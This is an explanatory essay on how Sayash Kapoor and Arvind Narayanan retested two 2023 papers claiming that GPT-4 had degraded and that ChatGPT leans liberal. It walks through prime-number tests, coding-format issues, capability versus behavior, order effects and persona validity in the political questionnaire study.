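# Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on the 2023 claims that GPT-4 got worse and that ChatGPT has a liberal bias

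## The two critics and the chatbots of 2023

In July and August 2023, two academic papers about chatbots from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, drew attention far beyond academia. Many people took the first as proof that GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, had gotten worse since its release in March. The second reported that ChatGPT favors the political left. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reran parts of both tests within days and argued in their newsletter that neither paper supported the conclusion people drew from it.

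The first paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, came from Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on four kinds of task and found that some scores had risen sharply and others had fallen sharply. Motoki and two co-authors published the second paper in the journal *Public Choice*. They found that the answers they got to a political questionnaire mostly agreed with those of Democrats.

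### Kapoor, Narayanan and AI Snake Oil

In the summer of 2023, Narayanan was a professor of computer science and the director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor was his doctoral student. Both roles appear in Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan Named in TIME100 AI* (2023), which announced that September that TIME magazine had put the two men on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Gilpin (2023), in *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People*, reported that they were also writing a book called *AI Snake Oil*, which was already the name of their newsletter.

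The name "AI Snake Oil" goes back to a talk by Narayanan, who put the slides online in November 2019. He expected few readers, but people downloaded them tens of thousands of times. The slides argued that much of what companies sell as AI does not work. A year later Kapoor, who had seen at Facebook how easily errors get into predictive models, took a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. A series of political science papers seemed to escape those limits, with AI far outperforming older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the papers and reported the results in the newsletter's founding post, AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. They reported that every paper claiming the advantage contained errors, and that once they corrected the errors, AI did no better than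 methods twenty years old.

Kapoor and Narayanan handled the chatbot papers of 2023 in much the same way, by retesting results that many people already believed. Their newsletter's stated purpose was to help readers tell real progress from hype while they developed their book in public. They did not hold that all AI is snake oil. Still, people who write a newsletter built on debunking have some interest in finding things to debunk, so their two rebuttals deserve the same scrutiny as the papers. In their favor, the first rebuttal went against their reputation as well-known critics of the AI industry, because in it they told other critics that the evidence against OpenAI's product was weak.

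In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after one of their essays, because they wanted to write less about the present effects of AI and more about its medium-term future. Kapoor has finished his doctorate. As of late November 2026, his Princeton University biography lists him as an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information, and he gives fall 2027 as his starting date. He is also a founder of STABL, a non-profit that studies how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced it in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

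In the slides for an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) credit both rebuttals to the two of them, with Narayanan's name first. The posts use "we" throughout and don't separate Kapoor's opinions from Narayanan's. The closest thing to a separate statement from Kapoor is his interview in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* about the first paper, and he took the same position there as in the joint post.

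### From language model to chatbot

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. The text a user types is called the prompt, and the model produces its reply by continuing the prompt piece by piece.

OpenAI makes its chatbots in two stages. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the first, pre-training, as having the model predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning ability this way, but it does not yet hold a conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "just a fancy autocomplete" at this point. Pre-training takes months for the largest models, and a company does not repeat it for a model it has already released.

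Fine-tuning, the second stage, turns the autocomplete into a chatbot. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, human trainers wrote sample conversations and then ranked the model's alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, and adjusted the chatbot to score higher. Fine-tuning also shapes which requests a chatbot refuses. It is cheap enough to do regularly, but it has side effects. James Zou, who co-wrote the drift paper (drift is change over time in the behavior of a model that a company offers under one name), compared fine-tuning to gene editing in Scientific American, since a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere.

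Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior in their first rebuttal, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Capability is what the model can do when a prompt brings the ability out, and behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say capability comes mainly from pre-training, while fine-tuning heavily affects behavior and can draw out or suppress a capability.

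People could use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT or through the API, and much of the confusion of 2023 comes from mixing up the two. ChatGPT is a website and app where anyone can type a question. The API (application programming interface) is a service for developers, whose own software sends prompts to a model and gets text back. OpenAI regularly adjusted the model inside ChatGPT, and users could not keep using an earlier one. In the API, OpenAI offered dated versions of a model, called snapshots. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that gpt-4-0314 was the version from 14 March and gpt-4-0613 the version from 13 June, while plain gpt-4 pointed to whichever version was current. OpenAI promised not to make changes to a snapshot that would affect its output.

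Snapshots made the drift paper possible, because in July 2023 a researcher could put the same question to the March and June models on the same day. The snapshots also limit what we can conclude about ChatGPT from the paper, because results from two API versions apply to the product only to the extent that it ran on those versions.

### Three models

The oldest of the three models that the two papers tested is text-davinci-003, a completion model. A developer sends it a block of free text and gets a continuation, without the separate turns of a chat. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would shut down text-davinci-003 and other older models on 4 January 2024. It also reported that the newer chat interface already accounted for 97% of the API use of its GPT models.

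GPT-3.5 is trickier because the name covers a family of models. OpenAI fine-tuned the original ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which also includes text-davinci-003. By the middle of 2023, though, the GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT was a different chat model, which developers knew as gpt-3.5-turbo. That model mattered most to the public because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their second rebuttal, AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which offered nothing else. The distinction will matter for the political bias paper, which tested text-davinci-003.

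OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It was more capable than GPT-3.5 but slower and much more expensive to run, and OpenAI offered it only to paying users. The company first gave developers access through a waitlist, then in July opened the model to all existing API customers with a record of payment. The people who complained about GPT-4 that summer were therefore mostly paying customers who used it heavily.

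### The complaint of March 2023

Four months before the drift paper, Kapoor and Narayanan criticized how OpenAI handled old versions of its models, after the company decided to drop Codex, a model for writing computer code. OpenAI announced on a Monday in March 2023 that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. The software developer Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a "major strategic misstep" because the three days' notice was reducing people's confidence in building on OpenAI's products.

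Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried about science. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and thought more had used it. Without Codex, nobody could check those results. They argued that a newer model is no substitute, because if a researcher reruns an experiment on it and gets a different answer, there is no way to tell whether the original paper was wrong or the model is simply different. After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex for an unspecified "limited period of time". The snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not reassure them either, since OpenAI planned to keep each for only three months. They recommended caution with closed models and pointed to openly available ones such as BLOOM, which researchers can store and run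 without a company's permission.

So before the drift paper existed, Kapoor and Narayanan had already raised the problem that Chen and colleagues give as a reason for studying drift, that it is hard to reproduce results from the "same" model when its owner keeps changing it. Kapoor and Narayanan could rerun the drift paper's tests in July only because OpenAI was still serving both snapshots. On 20 July, citing customer feedback, the company extended access to the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

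### "Lazier" and "dumber"

By then users had been complaining for months. On 3 June a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a post Futurism later quoted, that using GPT-4 was like driving a Ferrari for a month and then finding that it had turned into an old pickup. Others reported weaker logic, forgotten instructions and code with missing brackets. Users also complained about GPT-3.5. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) describes a 14 June forum post, titled in part "DO NOT DEPRECATE OLD ONE," whose writer found the new June snapshot much worse in French.

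These two complaints are different kinds of evidence. The developer who tested French named a particular snapshot, so anyone could have repeated the comparison. The Ferrari post went up ten days before OpenAI released the June version of GPT-4, and the plain name gpt-4 did not switch to that version until 27 June. If the post's author noticed a real change, it was probably inside ChatGPT, and a comparison of two API snapshots could detect it only indirectly. Reports of decline often mentioned a gap between GPT-4 in ChatGPT and in the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*.

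Alongside the complaints, a theory spread that OpenAI had cut quality to save on computing. The newsletter The Batch, in *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, lists this among several rumors of the time. The theory reached a wide audience on 12 July, when Barr's Business Insider article *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber.'* linked the decline to what several people had posted as leaked details of GPT-4's design. The posts described a "mixture of experts," a network that uses only a few of its parts for any given question, which makes each answer cheaper to produce. Sharon Zhou, the head of a startup that helps companies build language models, thought OpenAI was replacing one large GPT-4 with a group of smaller ones.

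The evidence for this was weak. A mixture of experts is a way of building a model, and the leaks, as Barr reported them, don't show that OpenAI adopted it after March. GPT-4 could have been built that way from the start. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Barr that OpenAI did seem to be giving up some quality for lower cost, but added that "this isn't scientific, it's anecdotal."

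The next day, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He said each new version was smarter than the last and guessed that people who use a model more heavily start to notice flaws they had missed before. He asked for examples. Outsiders had little means of checking his claim. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4 had left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people who were sure GPT-4 had declined took the denial as gaslighting.

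### The week of the drift paper

Chen and colleagues posted their paper on 18 July, five days after Welinder's denial, and it seemed to provide the missing proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Their most striking finding was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. "GPT-4 is getting worse over time, not better," began a widely shared Twitter post of 19 July, which Digital Trends reproduced. Its author added that the evidence until then had all been anecdotal, "But now we know." Futurism wrote that the study affirmed what users had been saying for more than a month, and the German broadcaster DW also wrote that it backed up their claims.

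Fortune reported in a headline the same day that ChatGPT had gone from answering "a simple math problem" correctly 98% of the time to 2%. In the article, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple*, Confino (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had been asked repeatedly whether 17077 is prime. Chen and colleagues had actually asked about 500 numbers, and 17077 was the example they printed. Ars Technica's headline on 20 July was more guarded, and Willison (2023) reused it for his own note, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*. Willison doubted the decline and suspected that the novelty had worn off. He thought the bigger story was that OpenAI published no release notes, which left developers building on a platform that changed every few months without explanation.

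In an update to its June announcement that day, OpenAI acknowledged that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse," though it said most of its measures had improved. This is weaker than Welinder's claim but compatible with it if "smarter" means smarter on average. It is also consistent with what the developer who tested French found.

Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Zaharia had confirmed he and his coauthors were not suggesting OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose. His coauthor Zou told Fortune that the main message was that drift happens and that people should keep measuring it. In August, Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether either model was getting better or worse.

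## Whether GPT-4 lost an ability or changed its habits

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the drift paper depends on distinguishing capability from behavior. A model has a capability if it gets something right that it could hardly have guessed, but a wrong answer shows only how it behaved with that prompt, because a better prompt might have worked. A lower score on one fixed prompt therefore can't show by itself that GPT-4 lost an ability between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues gave both versions the same prompts, which is a good way to find changes in behavior but doesn't reveal their cause.

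### The paper of July 2023

The four tasks in the first version of the paper were recognizing prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The prompt for the prime number task told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This often helps with problems that take several steps, because the model can base its answer on the reasoning it has already written.

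GPT-4's famous fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was on the prime test. For code, the researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, and counted the answers that ran exactly as the model gave them. GPT-4's score dropped from 52% to 10%. It also directly answered only 5% of the sensitive questions, down from 21%. OpenAI presumably wanted that, since the list included requests for ways to make money by breaking the law. On the visual puzzles, GPT-4 did slightly better than before.

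### Five hundred primes

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always prints "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always prints "no" would have scored zero. The test could not distinguish a model that had lost the ability to check for primes from one that had switched its usual answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), which the original test had left out, as they describe in AI as Normal Technology. The numbers came from the same range as the primes, roughly 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were "equally awful" and that each one guessed the answer its fine-tuning had made more likely.

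Kapoor and Narayanan also read the replies. When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed the primes it would have to try as divisors, then, without doing any of the divisions, answered that none of them divides 19997. The June version usually skipped the steps and answered only yes or no.

Kapoor and Narayanan had a simpler objection to the code test. The June model put extra text around its programs, including the triple quotation marks that make a chat window display text as code. LeetCode can't run a program with those marks in it, so the test counted helpful formatting as a failure.

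Kapoor told Scientific American that GPT-4's drop on primes could be an illusion. He suspected that the model had never been much good at recognizing primes, and that fine-tuning after March had shown it fewer primes and more composites, which moved its default answer from "yes" to "no." He also made the stronger claim that the model was "just mimicking reasoning, rather than actually performing that reasoning." In the same article, the Columbia computer scientist Kathy McKeown guessed that OpenAI had limited what the model may say for safety and had accidentally made it less talkative about primes, but neither she nor Kapoor had any way to check.

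### The authors' revisions

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August and again in October 2023. They now cite the rebuttal for findings similar to their own on default answers, and they test 1,000 numbers, the 500 primes plus 500 composites. On this set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. These figures permanently replaced the famous ones. They appear in a shorter workshop paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, and in the abstract of the final article in the Harvard Data Science Review, which Price (2024) reprinted in *Journal Article*.

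The revised paper breaks the answers down by type of number, and from this breakdown we can work out how each model did on primes and composites separately:

| Model | Primes right | Composites right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

Two of the four models were guessing. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but its figures of 49.9% and 48.8% add up to 98.7%). The March GPT-3.5 called about 85% of them composite, whether they were prime or not. But the March GPT-4 identified seven in ten composites correctly and hardly ever called a prime composite, which a fixed habit of saying "yes" can't produce.

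Chain-of-thought prompting accounts for much of the difference. The instruction to think step by step raised the March GPT-4's score by 24 points, from 59.6% without it. The June version scored 51% either way because it did not follow the instruction, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. The March GPT-3.5 gave its answer before its reasoning. Asked whether 17077 is prime, it answered "No" and then correctly explained why it is.

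A later version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" also added a second math task, which the rebuttal could not have addressed. A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 7306 gives 49 + 9 + 0 + 36 = 94, then 97, 130, 10 and finally 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in each of 500 short intervals. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that there was exactly one. Without the step-by-step instruction, it scored 27% in March and 32% in June.

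This is the strongest evidence in the paper that something real had changed. A default answer here gets about a third of the questions right, so the March model must have been doing a good part of the arithmetic. But the June model did no worse than the March model when neither wrote out its steps. The June model no longer worked through the problem when told to, and comparing two wordings doesn't show whether it still could have with a more insistent prompt.

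The rebuttal was right that extra text in GPT-4's answers caused the drop in its coding score. Once the researchers removed that text, the score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. That is nine more problems out of 50, which is weak evidence of improvement but enough to rule out a collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor do seem to have been mistaken in writing that the researchers had checked only whether the code would run, and not whether it was correct. According to the revised paper, which reports the same original scores of 52% in March and 10% in June, an answer counted only if LeetCode's automatic judge accepted it, and the judge tests for correctness.

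### Easy composites and hard ones

The two teams used very different composites, which explains how the March GPT-4 could call almost every composite prime in one test and get 70% of them right in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor under 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000.

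Neither team published a count of the easy composites, but it is simple to calculate. The range has 19,001 whole numbers, of which 2,094 are prime and 16,907 are composite. Of the composites, 13,933, or 82%, are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Another 906, about 5%, have no prime factor under 30. Each of these is a product of exactly two primes, since even the smallest product of three such primes (31 × 31 × 31 = 29,791) is too big. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore took all their composites from the hardest 5%, while a random sample of 500 composites would contain about 27 that hard.

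A very crude method would call a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise. This gets every prime right, along with 67% of all composites (11,401 of 16,907). It would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly what the March GPT-4 scored, but zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

That does not prove that the March GPT-4 looked only at last digits. The published totals don't show which composites it missed. But it called 147 of the 500 composites prime, and only about 88 numbers in such a sample have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so it must have missed dozens that are divisible by at least one of those numbers. One was 4323. In the published reply, GPT-4 divided 4323 by 3, correctly got 1441, and then added "with a remainder," as if the number were prime, though there is no remainder. It made the same mistake after correctly dividing 4323 by 11 to get 393.

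Other replies look more like real work. Chen and colleagues inspected eight randomly chosen replies and found the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic mistakes. When they asked again about 19997, the number from the rebuttal, the March GPT-4 wrote out 33 divisions, and all but six of the results are right to within 0.02. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in their notes that they would accept a reply giving the remainder for each possible factor as clear evidence of reasoning. This reply comes close to that standard, but it was a second attempt, and Chen and colleagues chose to print it because it was more detailed.

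"Equally awful" was therefore too strong. It fairly describes the models' results on hard composites, but on ordinary numbers the March GPT-4 and the June GPT-3.5 did clearly better than chance, though not by a reliable method. Kapoor's remark about mimicry goes too far for the same reason, and the results on happy numbers are even stronger evidence against it.

The claim that the paper contains no evidence of a lost capability is better supported. In their revisions, Chen and colleagues blame a decline in GPT-4's "ability to follow user instructions." Much of that decline involved formatting. When told to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, because by then it had started capitalizing the answer. Formatting changes could also raise scores. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.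 In the example Chen and colleagues give, the March version had found the right answer, but the software around it could not read the format.

Two results are harder to explain by a change in format. GPT-4 got worse at following two simple instructions at once, by 24 points when it had to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word. Its score on a medical licensing exam also fell, from 86.6% to about 82%. These may be small losses of capability, or they may be further changes in habit, since in the exam question printed in the paper GPT-4 again skipped the reasoning it was told to write.

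### When a capability counts as present

The distinction between capability and behavior needs a limit on how long we search for a prompt that works. If a model keeps a capability as long as some prompt would bring it out, nobody can ever show that the capability is gone, because there is always another prompt to try.

Researchers who study newer reasoning models have had to set such a limit. They usually measure pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's *k* answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will almost always fail if you ask it once, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k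 to measure what a model could potentially do. They concede that with an astronomical number of tries even random text would contain the solution, so they limit the number to what computers can practically run, up to about a thousand.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use a stricter standard. They hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and in practice they treat 128 failures in a row as enough. In their example, a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). They would say the model can't solve the problem, even though it can do every step.

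Nobody applied a test like this to the two versions of GPT-4. It would not have worked on the primes anyway, since a model that guesses will soon get a yes-or-no question right. So Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the paper had not shown a loss. They had much less support for the stronger idea that GPT-4 still had all its capabilities, except in coding, where the June version's 70% result is conclusive.

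### Whether fine-tuning can add or remove abilities

Kapoor and Narayanan expected a chatbot's capabilities to stay "largely the same over time" because they thought those capabilities came from pre-training. This was a reasonable view in 2023. Since then, companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts math or coding problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new.

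Yue and colleagues think it mostly does not. They compared models before and after such training and found that the trained models did better on a single try, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one math benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, though the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

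Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. The researchers showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of its ability, then went back to reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. The share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of half a point under ordinary reinforcement learning.

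Others report that reinforcement learning can add abilities without a teacher. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The models became able to solve some problems that had been out of reach, because small improvements in each step multiply. In their five-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to about 17%. Wang and colleagues consider this a new ability rather than an old one made reliable, but they grant that the model may have gained no new knowledge. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) goes further, reporting that a model can learn behaviors it would practically never have produced before if the reward is accurate and gives frequent enough feedback.

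*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether a skill was absent before reinforcement learning or just very rare. The answer may also depend on the model's state when the training starts, according to *Primitives and Paths* (2026). In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for instance, reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve when applied straight after pre-training, but only made existing skills more reliable when applied after fine-tuning on examples.

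Strictly speaking, then, the premise that capabilities come from pre-training alone is false. Even sceptics such as Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning through distillation, which means fine-tuning it on a stronger model's output.

For GPT-4, though, the question was whether fine-tuning can take abilities away, and the newer research is less divided on that. Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Wang and colleagues saw models lose particular skills while their average performance improved, and call this "capability erosion." In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, fine-tuning on worked examples lowered a model's average score on six benchmarks unrelated to math by 4 to 8 points. These results all come from models that outsiders can train, most of them far smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI's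 June update may not have removed any abilities. But they mean that in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor could not assume from the way chatbots are made, without testing, that GPT-4 had lost no abilities.

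## Whether ChatGPT holds political opinions

Unlike the questions in the prime test, most statements in a political questionnaire have no right answer, so a claim of bias depends on what researchers compare the model's answers with and how they got it to answer at all. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to both in the paper on ChatGPT's politics. The most damaging objection came from someone else, and Kapoor and Narayanan added it to their post as an update.

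### How the bias paper worked

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, tested ChatGPT with the Political Compass, a popular online quiz of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." The four possible responses run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with no neutral option, and the researchers scored them from 0 to 3. They asked ChatGPT to respond to each statement as itself, which they called the default, and as an average Democrat and an average Republican would. They counted it as bias if the default responses followed one party's much more closely than the other's.

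A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so they ran the questionnaire 100 times and shuffled the statements each time. They then averaged the answers to each statement by bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 answers at random from the 100 they had, with repeats allowed, taking the average, and doing this 1,000 times. Finally, they fitted a line through the 62 pairs of averages:

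default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer + error

They repeated this with "radical" versions of both personas, to check that the model could tell degrees of partisanship apart.

| Persona | β₁, standardized | β₁, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.957 | 0.838 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.935 | 0.601 |
| Average Republican | −0.118 | −0.193 |
| Radical Republican | −0.859 | −0.916 |

The standardized figure is the correlation between two sets of answers, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. The default answers followed the average Democrat's almost perfectly. Their correlation with the average Republican persona's answers was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two sets were unrelated rather than opposed. In Britain and Brazil, the default answers correlated closely with those of Labour supporters (0.98)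 and Lula supporters (0.97).

As a placebo test, the researchers had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral statements, for instance that people would rather have a relaxing vacation than a busy one. ChatGPT's default answers to these statements agreed strongly with both parties, as expected if the party labels alone were not producing the result. The researchers checked the statements by hand, but a few are not obviously neutral, such as those about eco-friendly products and "a diverse and inclusive community."

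The exact prompt matters more than any of these checks. Motoki and colleagues asked for the three responses together, in a single prompt that listed dozens of statements. They told the model to return a row for each one, containing the statement, "your choice," the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, always in that order. They also told it not to explain its answers.

### The wrong model

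Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology that Motoki and colleagues "didn't test ChatGPT!" They tested text-davinci-003, an older model that they named only in an online appendix, where they justified the choice by saying the model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, told the press that the research had used "version 3.5 of ChatGPT." The paper mentions ChatGPT 90 times, according to the Birchtree blog post *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*.

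The objection is correct, so the paper could not support a headline about the product people were using. But it does not explain the result, because Colin Fraser, who posted his own tests on Twitter, got the same general pattern from ChatGPT when he listed the parties in the same order as the paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accepted that earlier research had found left-leaning opinions in many language models from before ChatGPT. Their footnote mentions a test of text-davinci-002, which they say ChatGPT used in its first few months. The footnote is about that earlier research and doesn't concede anything about Motoki's paper.

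### The missing refusals

Kapoor and Narayanan asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 statements. GPT-4 refused to give one on 52 of them and answered 5 directly. On the other 5, it gave an opinion after a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 refused on 33 and answered 24 directly. With a forced-choice prompt, which made the models pick from a list of options, both answered directly about 80% of the time. With the bias paper's prompt, the model never refused. Kapoor and Narayanan guessed that a request for rows in a fixed format looks like it comes from another program, and that OpenAI had trained its models to comply with such requests so that apps would not break.

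Motoki and colleagues had themselves received a refusal when they asked ChatGPT in conversation where it stood on the Political Compass. It replied that it had no political opinions and could not be placed.

So the paper's prompt produced answers that an ordinary user would often not have received. This weakens any claim about the effect on users, but it does not show that the answers had no slant. The free version gave 24 direct answers out of 62, which is a lot, but Kapoor and Narayanan only counted refusals and did not report which way the direct answers leaned. They also counted replies that gave the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists, as refusals, though such replies can lean too. They wrote that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that the paper provided little evidence of it.

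### Which party comes first

Fraser found that ChatGPT agreed more often with whichever party, Democrats or Republicans, the prompt named first. Overall, it sided with the first-named party 81% of the time, according to the posts that Birchtree quotes.

Repeating the questionnaire cannot remove this kind of error, which researchers call an order effect. Suppose the order of the parties shifts the average Democrat's score on some statement by an amount *b*. The average over *n* rounds then equals the model's usual answer plus *b*, plus a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. On the most variable statement in the paper, the default answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so averaging 100 rounds cut the random error to about 0.09 on the 0–3 scale. Averaging did not reduce *b*, because it was the same in every round. Bootstrapping can't remove *b* either, because it resamples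 the same 100 answers. Nor did shuffling the statements remove it, because every row still asked for the Democrat before the Republican.

The placebo test could not have caught the problem. One possible mechanism is that the model tends to repeat its own choice in the next column. On political statements, that would make its default answers resemble those of whichever party comes next. On neutral statements, both parties give similar answers, so the test would not show the effect. None of the checks described in the paper reversed the order of the parties.

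This objection means the paper's main result is not evidence of a Democratic lean, but it does not prove that there was no lean. If ChatGPT had sided with Democrats 90% of the time when they came first, and with Republicans 72% of the time when they came first, it would still have sided with the first party 81% of the time on average, and the majority would still have flipped with the order. Yet it would have favored Democrats overall, by 59% to 41%. The posts that Birchtree quotes don't give the two figures separately. Fraser also tested ChatGPT rather than text-davinci-003, so the size of the order effect in the paper's own data is unknown.

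Putting many statements into one prompt also made the answers depend on each other, because the model computes each answer from text that includes its earlier ones. Kapoor and Narayanan cite strong evidence from Fraser that the model eventually stopped doing the task and gave every statement the same answer. Shuffling the statements spreads this error evenly across them but does not remove it.

Better designs were available at the time. In April 2023, Brookings' *The politics of AI* also forced ChatGPT to choose, but it used a new session for every query, put each assertion in both a positive and a negative form, and found that the order of the two did not matter.

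In a Mastodon post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, Narayanan wrote that the paper had at least four "independently" fatal flaws: the old model, the trick prompt, the order effect and the overlong prompt. Only the order effect is clearly fatal on its own. The overlong prompt may be too, but nobody has measured how much it changed the result.

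### The model's own Democrats and Republicans

Motoki and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers when playing a Democrat or a Republican to represent what each group thinks, although an earlier paper had used survey answers from real people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI warned that if ChatGPT is bad at playing a persona, it will appear biased in ordinary use "even when it isn't."

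The paper contains some evidence that the model was bad at impersonating people. Motoki and colleagues had it answer as members of several professions. Its answers as a soldier were closer to its answers as a Democrat than to those as a Republican, and its answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to the Republican ones, though surveys show that both groups favor Republicans. The researchers took this as further proof of bias, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the model's answers as a Democrat and as a Republican are a reliable standard for measuring bias.

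The answers to single statements raise the same doubt. For example, the model's average Republican agreed more strongly (2.41) than its average Democrat (2.01) that globalization should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations, while its radical Republican disagreed (0.81). The radical personas therefore show that the model distinguished "average" from "radical," but not that it portrayed either accurately.

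### What an opinion would be

These objections reflect a more general one that Kapoor and Narayanan raised about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire for people assumes that their answers reflect fairly stable attitudes. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nobody has clearly defined what a chatbot's "opinions" are, and that there is no reliable way to elicit them because the answers depend on the prompt.

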